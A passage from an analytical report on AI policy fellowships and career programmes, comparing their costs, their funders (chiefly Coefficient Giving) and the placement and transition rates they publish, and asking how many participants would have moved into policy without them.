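| Programme | Time | Money for the participant | Entry | What it can fairly be judged by |
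|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowship in Washington | 3 months, full-time | $21,000 | 17 fellows in summer 2026 | Quality of research, next job |
| IAPS fellowship | 3 months, full-time | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in some cities | Up to 45 fellows in 2027 | Quality of work, next job |
| FAS fellowship | 5 hours a week for 5 months | $5,000 | 3,700 applicants in 2026 | Whether anyone with authority takes up the proposal |
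| GovAI's US AI Policy Program | 5 hours a week for 12 weeks | None | Policy staff and researchers | What participants learn and use at work |
| Successif's advice | About 2 sessions on average | None | Mid-career and senior professionals | Whether clients find suitable jobs sooner |
| Horizon's Career Accelerator | Up to 5 hours a week in training, otherwise under 2 | Up to $100,000 on application | No minimum experience | Whether participants find policy jobs sooner |

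A GovAI fellow in Washington puts in about 480 hours, eight times as many as someone on the evening course. Given those hours and the $21,000 involved, it is reasonable to judge the fellowship by where the fellow is working a year later. That measure would make the evening course look more effective than it is, because everyone on it already worked in policy before it began. A better test of the course would be whether a congressional aide who took it later spotted a mistake in an AI bill that they would otherwise have missed.

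FAS has set itself a harder test, since its fellows are supposed to get their proposals adopted. The fellowship lasts five months, which is very short for changing a law, so most fellows will finish before their proposals are either adopted or rejected. FAS could check a year or two later whether an agency or a member of Congress had used them. Even if one had, an official might already have been planning the same thing.

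Successif and the Career Accelerator should arguably also get credit for talking some people out of a career move, since two conversations take far less time than a year in the wrong job.

### Do the programmes favour researchers?

In August 2025 Chris Clay argued that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. Clay had completed a selective fellowship for students who had not yet started university, then spent six months applying to other programmes without success. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, including governance, and found only three for people who didn't want to be researchers. Each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey on which skills were most valuable to recruit, 25 leaders in effective altruism put leadership, policy expertise and media engagement at the top.

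Clay thought the imbalance continued when organisations hired staff. A well-known research fellowship on a CV convinces an employer that the applicant cares about AI risk. Someone who has managed teams at a technology company has no equivalent credential, even if they have spent their evenings running a local AI safety group. Organisations therefore choose former researchers as managers and advocates, although those people may be best at research. Clay based this on about 30 hours of research and conversations, and acknowledged that there was very little data.

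One experienced recruiter disagreed with much of this, saying that plenty of effort already went into training people for government and that nobody had a good method for training leaders. They would also choose a researcher over someone with an MBA for a management job, because a researcher can learn to manage but a manager may never learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught maths to non-technical staff who all dropped out.

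That reply is stronger for a technical research team than for a policy organisation. Zwetsloot's experience of hiring for CSET suggested the opposite, and an aide who has to win votes for an amendment needs only the basics of AI. Clay's count also depends on whether placement fellowships qualify as training for non-researchers, since a year in a Senate office involves meetings and negotiation as well as research. If they do, government is better served than Clay suggested, and the gap is mainly in operations, management and communications.

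That gap may also exist because organisations are reluctant to give such work to beginners. A badly run event or payroll can do more damage than a weak research paper, which mostly wastes a mentor's time. Supervision is also scarce in research. MATS, which trains technical AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that technical organisations turned away promising candidates because they lacked senior people to supervise them. More entry-level fellowships, for researchers or anyone else, would not solve that problem.

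GovAI evidently accepts part of Clay's case. It lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement specialists among the people the field most needs. The call for its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited fellows to carry out a project of their own choice, while in the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project. Partners in summer 2026 included the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Past fellows have organised a series of events, planned an AI safety organisation's outreach and designed a training programme for policymakers.

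The new arrangement partly overcomes employers' reluctance. The partner picks a task it needs done, GovAI screens the fellow and pays the £12,000, and the partner sees the fellow's work before deciding whether to hire anyone. Funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, have also submitted projects to the track. IAPS has an applied track too, and its fellows have run policy workshops and helped assess grant applications. In late 2026, GovAI was advertising a one-year salaried post for people who want to start an organisation, with $150,000 in seed money from partner funders.

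These openings are still limited. GovAI's Washington fellows all do research, and GovAI expects the strongest applicants to its applied track to have relevant professional experience. The track would therefore be more useful to the technology manager in Clay's example than to someone who, like Clay, is looking for a first job.

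## Who pays, and what does a career move cost?

Max Katz went to the Senate as part of a 2022 fellowship class that cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 for each of its 15 fellows. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, the money went to the fellows and some of their hosts, and towards the cost of running the programme.

The fellowship's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz and Tuna fund. Open Philanthropy's staff advised the foundation on what to fund and also ran the fellowship. Now the money usually goes through a non-profit. For example, Coefficient Giving recommends a grant to Horizon or Talos, which spends it on fellows' pay and on its own staff, training and events. The host typically gets free labour instead of cash.

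### Coefficient Giving's grants

Funders call this kind of spending "capacity building", meaning work that increases the number and skill of people in a field. Asya Bergal (2026), who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, writes that the team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Only part of that went towards policy careers. The biggest recipients she names include the technical programme MATS, BlueDot, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and university groups.

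A separate team for technical AI safety gave more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work that year. AI policy fellowships are a small part of that budget.

The table lists the main recorded grants to programmes that prepare people for AI policy. Some figures come from secondary sites. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* copies the funder's own entry, and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* draws on US tax filings.

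| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $2,537,600 | December 2021, for two years | Research and training | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | $11,837,990 | 2022 | General support | Grantable |
| GovAI | $3,000,000 | May 2023 | General support | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | $2,500,000 | 2024 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Talos | $662,378 | 2024 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
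| GovAI | $2,995,207 | February 2025 | General support, in two grants | Longterm Wiki |
| GovAI | $441,613 | February 2025 | Research and training | Longterm Wiki |
| GovAI | $2,800,000 | June 2025 | General support | Good Ventures |
| ERA | About $2,344,000 | 2025 | Two fellowships and a conference | Longterm Wiki |
| Successif | $1,149,000 | Over two years | Career advice | Open Philanthropy |

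GovAI's grants in the table total about $14.3 million, and it received at least one more grant, in May 2025. GovAI also uses this money for its own research, so dividing the total by its number of fellows would greatly overstate the cost of a fellowship.

Grantable dates Horizon's grant to 2023, but the money appears in Horizon's accounts for 2022, when it had two employees and spent $222,005. Horizon spent $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, according to Civic Intelligence, another site that compiles tax filings. The first grant could have covered all of that spending, but Horizon raised another $17.4 million over those two years. It ended 2024 with $19.9 million in net assets, equal to nearly four years of spending at the 2024 rate.

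Those reserves won't last as long now that Horizon has a bigger cohort. Each mid-level fellow in 2026 costs up to $134,000 a year in salary and allowances, based on the rates in Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. A full year at that rate for all 35 fellows would cost $4.7 million, almost as much as Horizon spent in total in 2024. The actual cost will be lower because some fellows are junior.

Coefficient Giving also pays individuals directly. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it offered people flexible support to explore AI policy careers, and some applicants were waiting to hear from graduate schools before they accepted, according to Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*. Individuals can now apply for funding for full-time or part-time projects through *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, and most can expect a decision within three months. A direct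 grant avoids the cost of a programme's staff, but the recipient has to manage without their help, which is probably a bigger loss for someone who knows nobody in policy.

### The other funders

Grantable counts 11 funders that gave Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures supplied 39% of it. Another 58% came through National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. A donor pays into an account at one of these charities and later recommends where the money goes, but the tax filing names only the charity. Outsiders therefore can't tell who gave that 58%, how many donors there were, or whether any of them also give to Good Ventures.

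Founders Pledge is not among the 11. It recommends Horizon to donors, who may then give through accounts like these, so its influence on Horizon's income is also hard to trace.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave GovAI $756,000 in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* shows that only $60,000 of this was an ordinary grant. The rest included money from a matching pledge, which adds to what other donors give. SFF also gave $189,000 in 2023 to FAI, Horizon's workshop partner. The Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker linked to effective altruism, supports individuals. Bergal's examples include the founder of Apollo Research, who began technical AI safety research in 2022 with a grant from the fund.

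The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, is a smaller funder of Talos. In July 2026 it announced a $129,000 grant for the fellowship (*Talos Network*, 2026), around 5% of what Talos planned to spend that year.

Horizon also funds other organisations that run fellowships. The grants database Impala lists $544,000 to FAS, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. These organisations have their own funders too and select their own fellows, but because they share Horizon as a funder, the number of programmes overstates the number of independent funding sources.

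### Why pay for people instead of the work itself?

Bergal's case for capacity building starts with what its supporters call the multiplier argument. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do useful work for the rest of their life, instead of spending that time on the work directly, could almost double their own lifetime achievement.

Suppose someone with 40 working years ahead spends one of them on recruitment, and any recruit starts a year later and then works for 39 years. In years worked, the recruiter's year breaks even if the chance of gaining a recruit is only about one in 40.

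Bergal points out that the argument depends on the value of the work the recruiter would otherwise have done, and on whether people of similar talent can be persuaded to join. She offers surveys of people's careers as evidence that they can be persuaded. She relies on intuition to value the recruiter's other work, and says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct work. Direct work can also attract people. For example, a think tank that writes a good AI bill may inspire more newcomers than a workshop about writing bills.

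The arithmetic also depends on a long career. Coefficient Giving wrote in its May 2026 hiring appeal that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to take over AI research entirely within a year or two. If policy decisions matter mainly over the next five years, a year spent on recruitment uses up one year of work and gains at most four, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds one in four. A funder who expects change that soon should favour people who can start senior jobs quickly over students who need years of training. Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship and Talos's programme for senior professionals fit that view better than most of the courses.

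In the multiplier argument, decades of recruits' work count as a benefit, but somebody also has to pay their salaries for those decades, and a think tank with money for one analyst can't employ two. If a recruit takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field gains almost nothing. A commenter on Talos's appeal to donors raised this as their biggest question, and Talos hadn't listed it among its uncertainties.

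Placements make the choice between training people and paying for direct work less stark. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office reads bills and advises colleagues from the start, so part of the $191,000 spent on each member of Katz's class paid for a year of policy work. Even if a fellow went straight back to industry, the office would have benefited from that year's work, a benefit that an online course doesn't provide.

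Bergal thinks many of the people organisations such as GovAI and RAND are now hiring for policy or technical work could found or help lead a top capacity-building organisation, and would have more impact that way. Buck Shlegeris, who works on technical AI safety at Redwood Research, told her that people able to do this should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many there were. If every capable policy analyst took this advice, the new programmes would struggle to find people to teach policy.

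A programme can also multiply harm. Bergal mentions the risks of misrepresenting ideas to the public, putting off potential sympathisers, and giving power to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruism donor convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger, but she calls this an overall judgement and gives no calculation.

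### What Talos spends per fellow

Talos Network planned a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year, or about €50,000 per fellow. Talos says that 58 of its 83 alumni, or 70%, moved into relevant jobs between 2022 and 2025. If the 2026 fellows moved into such jobs at the same rate, about 35 would do so, at a cost of about €71,000 each.

Much of this money pays for things other than stipends. Talos prices a six-month junior placement at €20,000 and a fellow's attendance at the Brussels summit at €1,000. Even if all 50 fellows received both, the total cost would be €1.05 million, leaving €1.45 million for senior placements, teaching, recruitment, events for more than 100 alumni, and staff.

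Staff probably account for a large share of the cost. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* lists a team of six, including two people in operations, and describes a plan to expand it to at least 15. Fifteen people at an assumed €70,000 each would cost just over €1 million. This spending may be justified, because someone has to read the applications and persuade think tanks to take fellows, and Talos might get worse results if it spent less on either.

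The cost per career move is rough, and it changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Moves among 50 fellows | Cost per move |
|---|---|---|
| 70% move, as Talos reports for past alumni | 35 | €71,000 |
| 50% move | 25 | €100,000 |
| 70% move, but half would have done so anyway | 17.5 additional moves | €143,000 |

The 50% rate roughly matches Conrad's goals for 2030, which were more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers, so it is not especially pessimistic. The third row uses an invented figure because nobody knows how many alumni would have found such jobs without Talos.

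€50,000 could be too high for an ordinary fellow, because the budget includes the launch of the senior programme, whose participants may not be among the 50 fellows. But the budget leaves out the hours that fellows give up to study and that hosts spend supervising them, which would raise the figure. The budget is also for 2026, whereas the 70% comes from earlier and smaller cohorts.

Talos already has its staff and course in place, so a donor who gives it another €20,000 pays for one more placement. Talos gives no estimate of how much a placement raises a fellow's chance of getting a relevant job. If the chance rose from 60% to 80%, five placements would produce one additional career move on average, at a cost of €100,000. If it rose from 40% to 80%, the cost would be €50,000.

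Talos's senior placements pay €50,000 for 12 months, only a quarter more per month than its junior ones. Horizon pays its senior fellows at least $190,000 a year. Salaries are generally lower in Brussels than in Washington, but €50,000 may still mean a large pay cut for someone with ten years' experience. That could limit Talos to candidates who can afford the cut.

### Relying on one funder

Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving. Talos says this allowed it to build quickly and test its model. But the programme could close if Coefficient Giving withdrew its support, even if the fellows were doing well.

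Finding replacements has been slow. Conrad hoped that at least five major foundations would each give more than $1 million a year, but his appeal on the donation site Manifund raised nothing. For 2026, Talos expected previous donors to cover about 80% of its budget and wanted the other €500,000 from a wider group. It set out to raise the first €200,000 during the winter giving season, enough to pay for ten junior placements in European government institutions that are uneasy about a single American donor.

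A dominant funder can also hold programmes back when its own staff are overstretched. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. It says that if it hires one fewer person, that money will usually sit unused for another year. A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF found this hard to believe, and named five organisations, including the technical programme MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well.

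A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. They may want money from other donors, which is scarcer, or their extra work may be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for a grant. They may also be waiting for staff to investigate a renewal, or have found new uses for money soon after their last grant. The last two reasons largely support the commenter's complaint, since a programme can be worth funding and still have to wait.

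Adding funders helps less if they all take advice from the same people. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety donors, some with billions to give, so a programme could have ten donors and still depend heavily on one organisation's opinion. That opinion can be wrong, and another commenter on the hiring appeal thought Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Somebody else noted that its examples of grantmakers hired straight from university had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. People with similar backgrounds may well overlook the same candidates.

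### Should funders use formal criteria?

The former head of a Washington advocacy group argued in 2025 that AI safety funders choose grants too informally. He had an obvious interest, because the main funders had turned his group down and it had run out of money. But he also had relevant experience from five years of managing grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could see in advance how many points they would earn for, say, providing the number of apartments they had promised.

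He found nothing similar in AI governance. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations, such as an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighed them as a whole. In its rejection email, it praised some of his group's work and doubted the group's political skill, but gave no score or benchmark for either. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5, but each evaluator could decide what deserved a high score. He wanted funders to publish their criteria with points attached, and to be free to overrule the total if they explained why.

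Grantmakers gave him several answers. One feared that applicants would chase the targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another had once favoured a common measure of risk reduced per dollar, but now found such estimates too difficult and relied on qualitative judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no single set of criteria to publish.

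The worry about targets is serious for career programmes. A funder that awarded points for the share of alumni in policy jobs would encourage programmes to admit people like Joseph Keller, who already worked in policy, over people like Katz. The critic proposed solving such problems by adding more criteria. A funder could give more credit for fellows with no policy experience, but programmes might then turn down experienced people who would have done more good in senior posts.

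Funders probably can't avoid relying on judgement, but they could make their judgements easier to check. Open Philanthropy's three-sentence public entry for its $662,378 grant to Talos describes Talos as a talent development organisation and places the grant within the funder's work on AI risk, but includes no expected results. If Open Philanthropy had also published a prediction of how many fellows new to policy would hold a policy job two years later, Talos would have known what its main funder hoped for, and other donors could later have compared the prediction with what happened.

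## What do the published placement rates measure?

Suppose a chip engineer joins a fellowship and spends a year in a senator's office. The programme's placement rate is the share of fellows who obtain a placement during the programme, so she counts towards it as soon as the office accepts her. If she then gets a policy job at a think tank, she also counts towards the transition rate, the share of alumni who hold a relevant job after the programme ends. A retention rate would include her only if she still worked in the field some years later. The programme would need a separate measure to show whether her job gave her any influence over AI policy.

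Most of the published figures are transition rates. The Horizon Institute for Public Service told applicants in July 2026 that over 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Talos Network reports 70%, GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a rate of about 60%, and BlueDot Impact advertises 25%. The programmes should not be ranked by these numbers, because each organisation chose whom to count, when to check and which jobs to call relevant.

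| Programme | Published figure | Who counts | When | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (placement) | 100%, later "nearly 100%" | Fellows it has admitted | During the programme | A placement that Horizon pays for |
| Horizon (transition) | 100%, later over 90% | Fellows who have finished, number not given | At some point after the fellowship | A full-time job in policy or government |
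| Talos (transition) | 70% (58 of 83) | Alumni from 2022 to 2025 | No fixed date | A role contributing directly to AI policy and safety |
| GovAI (transition) | About 60% | Alumni, number not given | One year after the fellowship | A longer-term role in AI governance |
| BlueDot (transition) | 25% | Graduates, number not given | Within six months of a course | An "impactful" role, not defined |
| ERA | No rate | 27 selected alumni, out of more than 200 fellows | No fixed date | Work on risks from the most advanced AI |

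The organisations compiled these figures themselves, often for people they wanted to persuade. Horizon's figures appear in calls for applicants and job adverts, and Talos's 70% comes from an appeal for donations.

### The 100% placement rate

A January 2026 job advert from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, gave the placement rate as 100%. Horizon arranges the placements and pays the salaries, so the rate mainly shows that Washington offices will accept carefully chosen people at no cost. Horizon can also keep the rate high by admitting only people it expects to place, because rejected applicants aren't counted.

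A fall in the rate would be more informative. If ten of the 35 fellows in the 2026 cohort had failed to find a host, Horizon would have learned that it had more fellows than hosts would take, even for free.

A low placement rate can also be harmless. In his 2025 appeal for Talos, Conrad described 17 think tank placements and plans for 35 to 40 new fellows. If those 17 were all the placements available in a year, fewer than half of the fellows could have had one. Talos would then have a much lower placement rate than Horizon only because it admits people to its course without promising them a placement.

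A harder test is whether an employer later hires the fellow with its own money. Conrad writes that many Talos placements turn into full-time jobs, but doesn't say how many. At TechCongress, 27% of the first 130 fellows became full-time congressional staff, with salaries paid by Congress.

Even a simple count of placements can be unclear. In its January advert, Horizon says that more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements since 2022, but further down it says the fellowship had helped more than 100 experts "fill vital roles". The larger figure probably includes some of the 35 fellows Horizon was still training at the time.

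### Which jobs count as a transition?

Horizon's transition rate was once 100% too. By January 2025, Founders Pledge had reported that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service, though it said it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows at the time of the report, but many must still have been in their placements, which can last two years. If only 20 had finished, a programme with a true long-run rate of 86% would still have shown a 100% rate about one time in 20.

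For its 2026 fellowship, the Horizon Institute for Public Service wrote that more than 90% of its "dozens of alumni" had moved into policy and government jobs. With 40 alumni, for example, that would leave at most three who had not. The drop from 100% may therefore reflect only a few people, so it is poor evidence that the programme got worse.

Horizon doesn't say when it checks what jobs its alumni hold. An alumnus who joined a federal agency and left five months later still counts as having "transitioned" to a government job. The job also needn't involve AI. That is reasonable for a programme that also trains biotechnology specialists, but it makes the rate less useful to a donor who cares only about AI.

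TechCongress's placement rate depends heavily on which jobs count as relevant. Its fellows split roughly evenly between government, non-profits and industry. It could report a rate of 27% by counting only congressional staff, about 33% by counting all government jobs, about 67% by adding non-profits, or close to 100% by adding industry as well.

Universities deal with this by publishing a breakdown by sector. Georgetown McCourt School's *Employment Outcomes* shows that 95% of the policy school's 2024 graduates had a job or had accepted an offer within six months. It also shows that 43% worked in the public sector, 26% in non-profits and 28% in the private sector. A reader who wants to know how many graduates went into government can use the 43% figure instead of the 95%.

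GovAI comes closest to this among the AI policy programmes. It checks a year after the fellowship, counts only longer-term jobs in AI governance, and describes what the other 40% do. Most of them are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. Talos's definition covers AI safety as well as policy, and doesn't exclude temporary jobs. If a quarter of GovAI's 40% were in temporary or AI safety roles, a definition like Talos's could raise GovAI's rate from 60% to 70%.

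GovAI's figure has gaps too. The report doesn't give the number of alumni counted or their cohorts. Anyone who had been out for a year by early 2026 must have finished by early 2025, so the 60% can't include the first Washington fellows, who started in October 2025. It also leaves out most of the 2025 intake, GovAI's largest to that point. The report puts that intake at 81 in one place and 74 in another.

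BlueDot's 25% is the hardest to interpret. BlueDot's website doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it arrived at the figure. BlueDot claims more than 10,000 alumni, a quarter of whom would be 2,500 people, yet it says on the same page that only "a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. Its recent graduates could make up much of the field, but more likely the 25% is a share of a smaller group, such as people who answered a survey, or counts a broad range of jobs. Some graduates may also have had such a job before they took the course.

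ERA avoids these problems by not publishing a rate. Dividing its 27 named alumni by its 200 fellows would give about 13%, but ERA chose the 27 as examples, not as a full list of successes. It lists four of them under GovAI without job titles. GovAI employs permanent researchers but also hosts three-month fellows and one-year visitors, so readers can't tell from the employer's name alone whether these four have lasting jobs.

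### How firm is Talos's 70%?

Talos is unusual in publishing both the number of successes and the number of alumni, so readers can estimate how much chance could affect its rate. With 58 successes among 83 alumni, the rate *p* is 0.699 and its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/83), or about 0.05. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. The Wilson method, which works better for small groups, gives an interval of about 59% to 79%.

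The interval is based on treating the 83 alumni as a sample of the people Talos might train, so it is mainly useful for judging what to expect from the programme in future. The success rate of a single new cohort would vary even more. If Talos trained another 50 people under the same conditions, about 27 to 43 successes would be unsurprising.

These calculations assume that Talos counted the right people and classified their jobs correctly. In the same appeal, Talos mentions an alumni network of more than 100 professionals, but its transition rate covers 83. With a total of 100, the rate would fall to 58% if none of the other 17 had a relevant job and rise to 75% if all of them did.

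Talos probably left the autumn 2025 cohort out of its count of 83, and would have been right to, because those people had only just finished. Conrad counted 66 graduates in his 2025 appeal, and Mason-Williams, the doctoral student who took the course that spring, remembered a cohort of 20. These add up to 86, close to 83, and the autumn cohort would then bring the network to about 100.

However, that would mean some of the 83 had also finished only months earlier. A few may have been in placements that Talos was paying for, and Talos doesn't say whether it counts those as relevant roles. If ten of its 58 successes were such placements, 48 of the 83 alumni (58%) would have had a job that someone else paid for.

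Missing people matter far more in surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) surveyed alumni of the technical programme MATS and found that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, including interns and independent researchers. Only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, replied. The table shows how much the missing alumni could change that rate and two others.

| Group | Reported rate | If all missing people failed | If all missing people succeeded |
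|---|---|---|---|
| Talos alumni, assuming 100 in total | 70% | 58% | 75% |
| Alumni of the technical programme MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Clay's LinkedIn profiles, nine programmes | 80% | 27% to 40% | 90% to 93% |

The extremes are unlikely, because people who have left a field may ignore a survey about it, but so may busy officials who are still in it. MATS expects the first effect to be stronger. It describes the 123 people who answered its 2025 survey as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

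That survey also shows how easily job categories can mislead. Among 18 respondents from one recent cohort, MATS records 94% as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Either nearly all of them count in both categories, or the coding contains a mistake.

### Clay's 647 fellows

The last row of the table comes from *Where do AI safety fellows go?* by Chris Clay, who had criticised the field for favouring researchers. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and recorded which other fellowships they had done.

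| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship | Before this one | After this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (technical) | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA (technical and governance) | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal (technical and governance) | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart (technical) | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
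| PIBBSS (technical) | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell (journalism) | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Overall, 139 people had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. Talos fellows were unusually likely to have done another fellowship, but with only 62 profiles, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 45%, and much of the gap between Talos and the average could be chance. ERA's pattern is more distinctive, with twice as many fellows going on to another programme as coming from one. Clay concluded that ERA acts as a feeder for other fellowships.

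GovAI has close links to the other governance programmes. Clay found 13 direct moves in either direction between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. The technical programme MATS has equally strong links with three other technical programmes, but Clay found nearly twice as many profiles for MATS as for GovAI.

Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni, because the rest don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. One commenter noted that MATS claims 446 alumni, while Clay counted 218, and suspected that people who had left the field were more likely to be missing from Clay's data. The data would also make repeat fellowships look rarer than they are, because people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles and current fellows haven't had time to do another one.

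Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For example, there are nine moves between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row have done any other fellowship. At least some of the people who made those moves are probably missing from that row.

Clay was less thorough about jobs. AI tools extracted information from the profiles, and Clay then judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. Around 80% of alumni were still working in the field, most of them at non-profits. Clay describes this figure as a rough indication. It also combines technical and governance careers, so it can't be used to check GovAI's 60%.

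### One career, two successes

GovAI probably also counts Claire Dennis, the ERA alumna now at Microsoft, as a success, since its annual report mentions that one of its year-long scholars moved to Microsoft in 2025. Neither organisation has said anything false, but adding their successes together would count her career twice.

The same could happen with the former Foreign Office official who went from GovAI's winter fellowship to IAPS in 2026. If he takes a job in AI policy, both programmes can count him in their transition rates. They could do so even if he went back to the Foreign Office.

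The nine rows in Clay's table add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than the total, presumably because some people appear under two programmes.

Suppose a funder supports two programmes that each train 100 people, and 20 people attend both. If 70% of each group find relevant jobs, including 14 people who attended both, the programmes will report 140 successes between them, but only 126 people will have found jobs. The funder will also have paid for two fellowships for each of those 14 people, so its cost per career should include both. Coefficient Giving, which supports GovAI, ERA and Talos, would need names or some other way of matching people across programmes to correct for this double counting.

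Clay thought it didn't seem "enormously efficient" that more than one in ten fellows went on to another fellowship. One reader replied that fellowships provide money and mentoring during a career change, and that some people need three months of that and others six, so a second fellowship may just be part of a longer transition. Another commenter compared doing several fellowships to undergraduates interning at different companies, and said that about 10% of each cohort at MATS, a technical programme, had attended it before.

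This is a good defence of repeat fellowships. A newcomer who studies the field at ERA and then writes a serious policy paper at GovAI may well need both. A commenter who had applied to several programmes also saw GovAI as more senior than ERA or Talos, which fits the number of people who go on from ERA. But some fellows may return mainly because they need an income, and one reader wondered whether grants would suit them better. Even if a second fellowship is useful, a programme that counts it as a relevant job will report a success before the fellow has found lasting work.

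### Staying in the field and having influence

Retention is harder to measure because most alumni are recent. GovAI's one-year check is the longest fixed follow-up among the rates above. Clay lists retention after one, two and three years among the questions the dataset could help answer. GovAI could measure retention for its own fellows, since it has now built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers.

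Influence is even harder to measure, but Conrad's 2030 goals for Talos at least separate it from employment. Besides the 200 career moves, he wanted more than ten alumni to hold "highly significant roles", such as senior posts at influential organisations. Talos could therefore meet both goals if only about one in 20 of the people it moved into the field reached such a role, whereas a transition rate counts every move equally.

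Talos also cites a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours about hiring at AI safety organisations as independent validation of its success. The survey ranked Talos second as a source of AI policy talent. This is good outside evidence that employers value Talos fellows, but it can't confirm that 70% of alumni found relevant jobs, because a large programme could supply many good recruits even if most of its alumni did not find such jobs.

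People also disagree about which jobs are good outcomes. One reader asked Clay how many fellows worked for the companies building the most advanced AI, and in what roles. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. This estimate may include people who work on policy at those companies. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the places where its 2025 fellows have taken influential roles, but the reader described such companies as the ones creating the risks. GovAI could therefore count a fellow who joined Anthropic's policy team as a success even if one of its donors considered that a failure.

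## Would participants have made the move anyway?

Talos's 70% almost certainly includes some alumni who would have found jobs in AI policy without Talos. To measure what a programme changes for its participants, an evaluator has to subtract such people:

Effect on participants = share now in relevant jobs − share who would have been in relevant jobs without the programme

Programmes publish the share of participants now in relevant jobs, but nobody can observe what share would have been in such jobs without the programme, because the same person cannot both take a fellowship and go without it.

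Suppose a programme spends €2.5 million on 50 fellows and 70% of them end up in relevant jobs. If 50% would have got such jobs anyway, the effect is 20 percentage points, so the programme has added 10 people to the field, not 35, at a cost of €250,000 each. The 50% is invented, and the cost per extra person changes a lot with it.

| Share who would have got there anyway | Extra people among 50 fellows | Cost per extra person |
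|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | €83,000 |
| 30% | 20 | €125,000 |
| 50% | 10 | €250,000 |
| 60% | 5 | €500,000 |
| 70% | 0 | No extra people |

Ranking programmes by their published rates can put them in the wrong order. For example, 95% of congressional aides who take a course might work in policy a year later, when 90% would have done so anyway. A fellowship for chip engineers might get only 40% of its fellows into policy, but only 10% would have gone without it. For every 100 participants, the fellowship adds 30 people and the course adds five.

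"Without the programme" is also ambiguous. If only Horizon closed, some of its fellows would go to TechCongress or AAAS instead, so Horizon's own effect could be small even if the three programmes together had a large effect. A donor deciding whether to support Horizon should ask what would happen if it alone closed. Coefficient Giving funds so many of these programmes that it also needs to know what would happen if they all closed.

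### Why selective programmes are hard to judge

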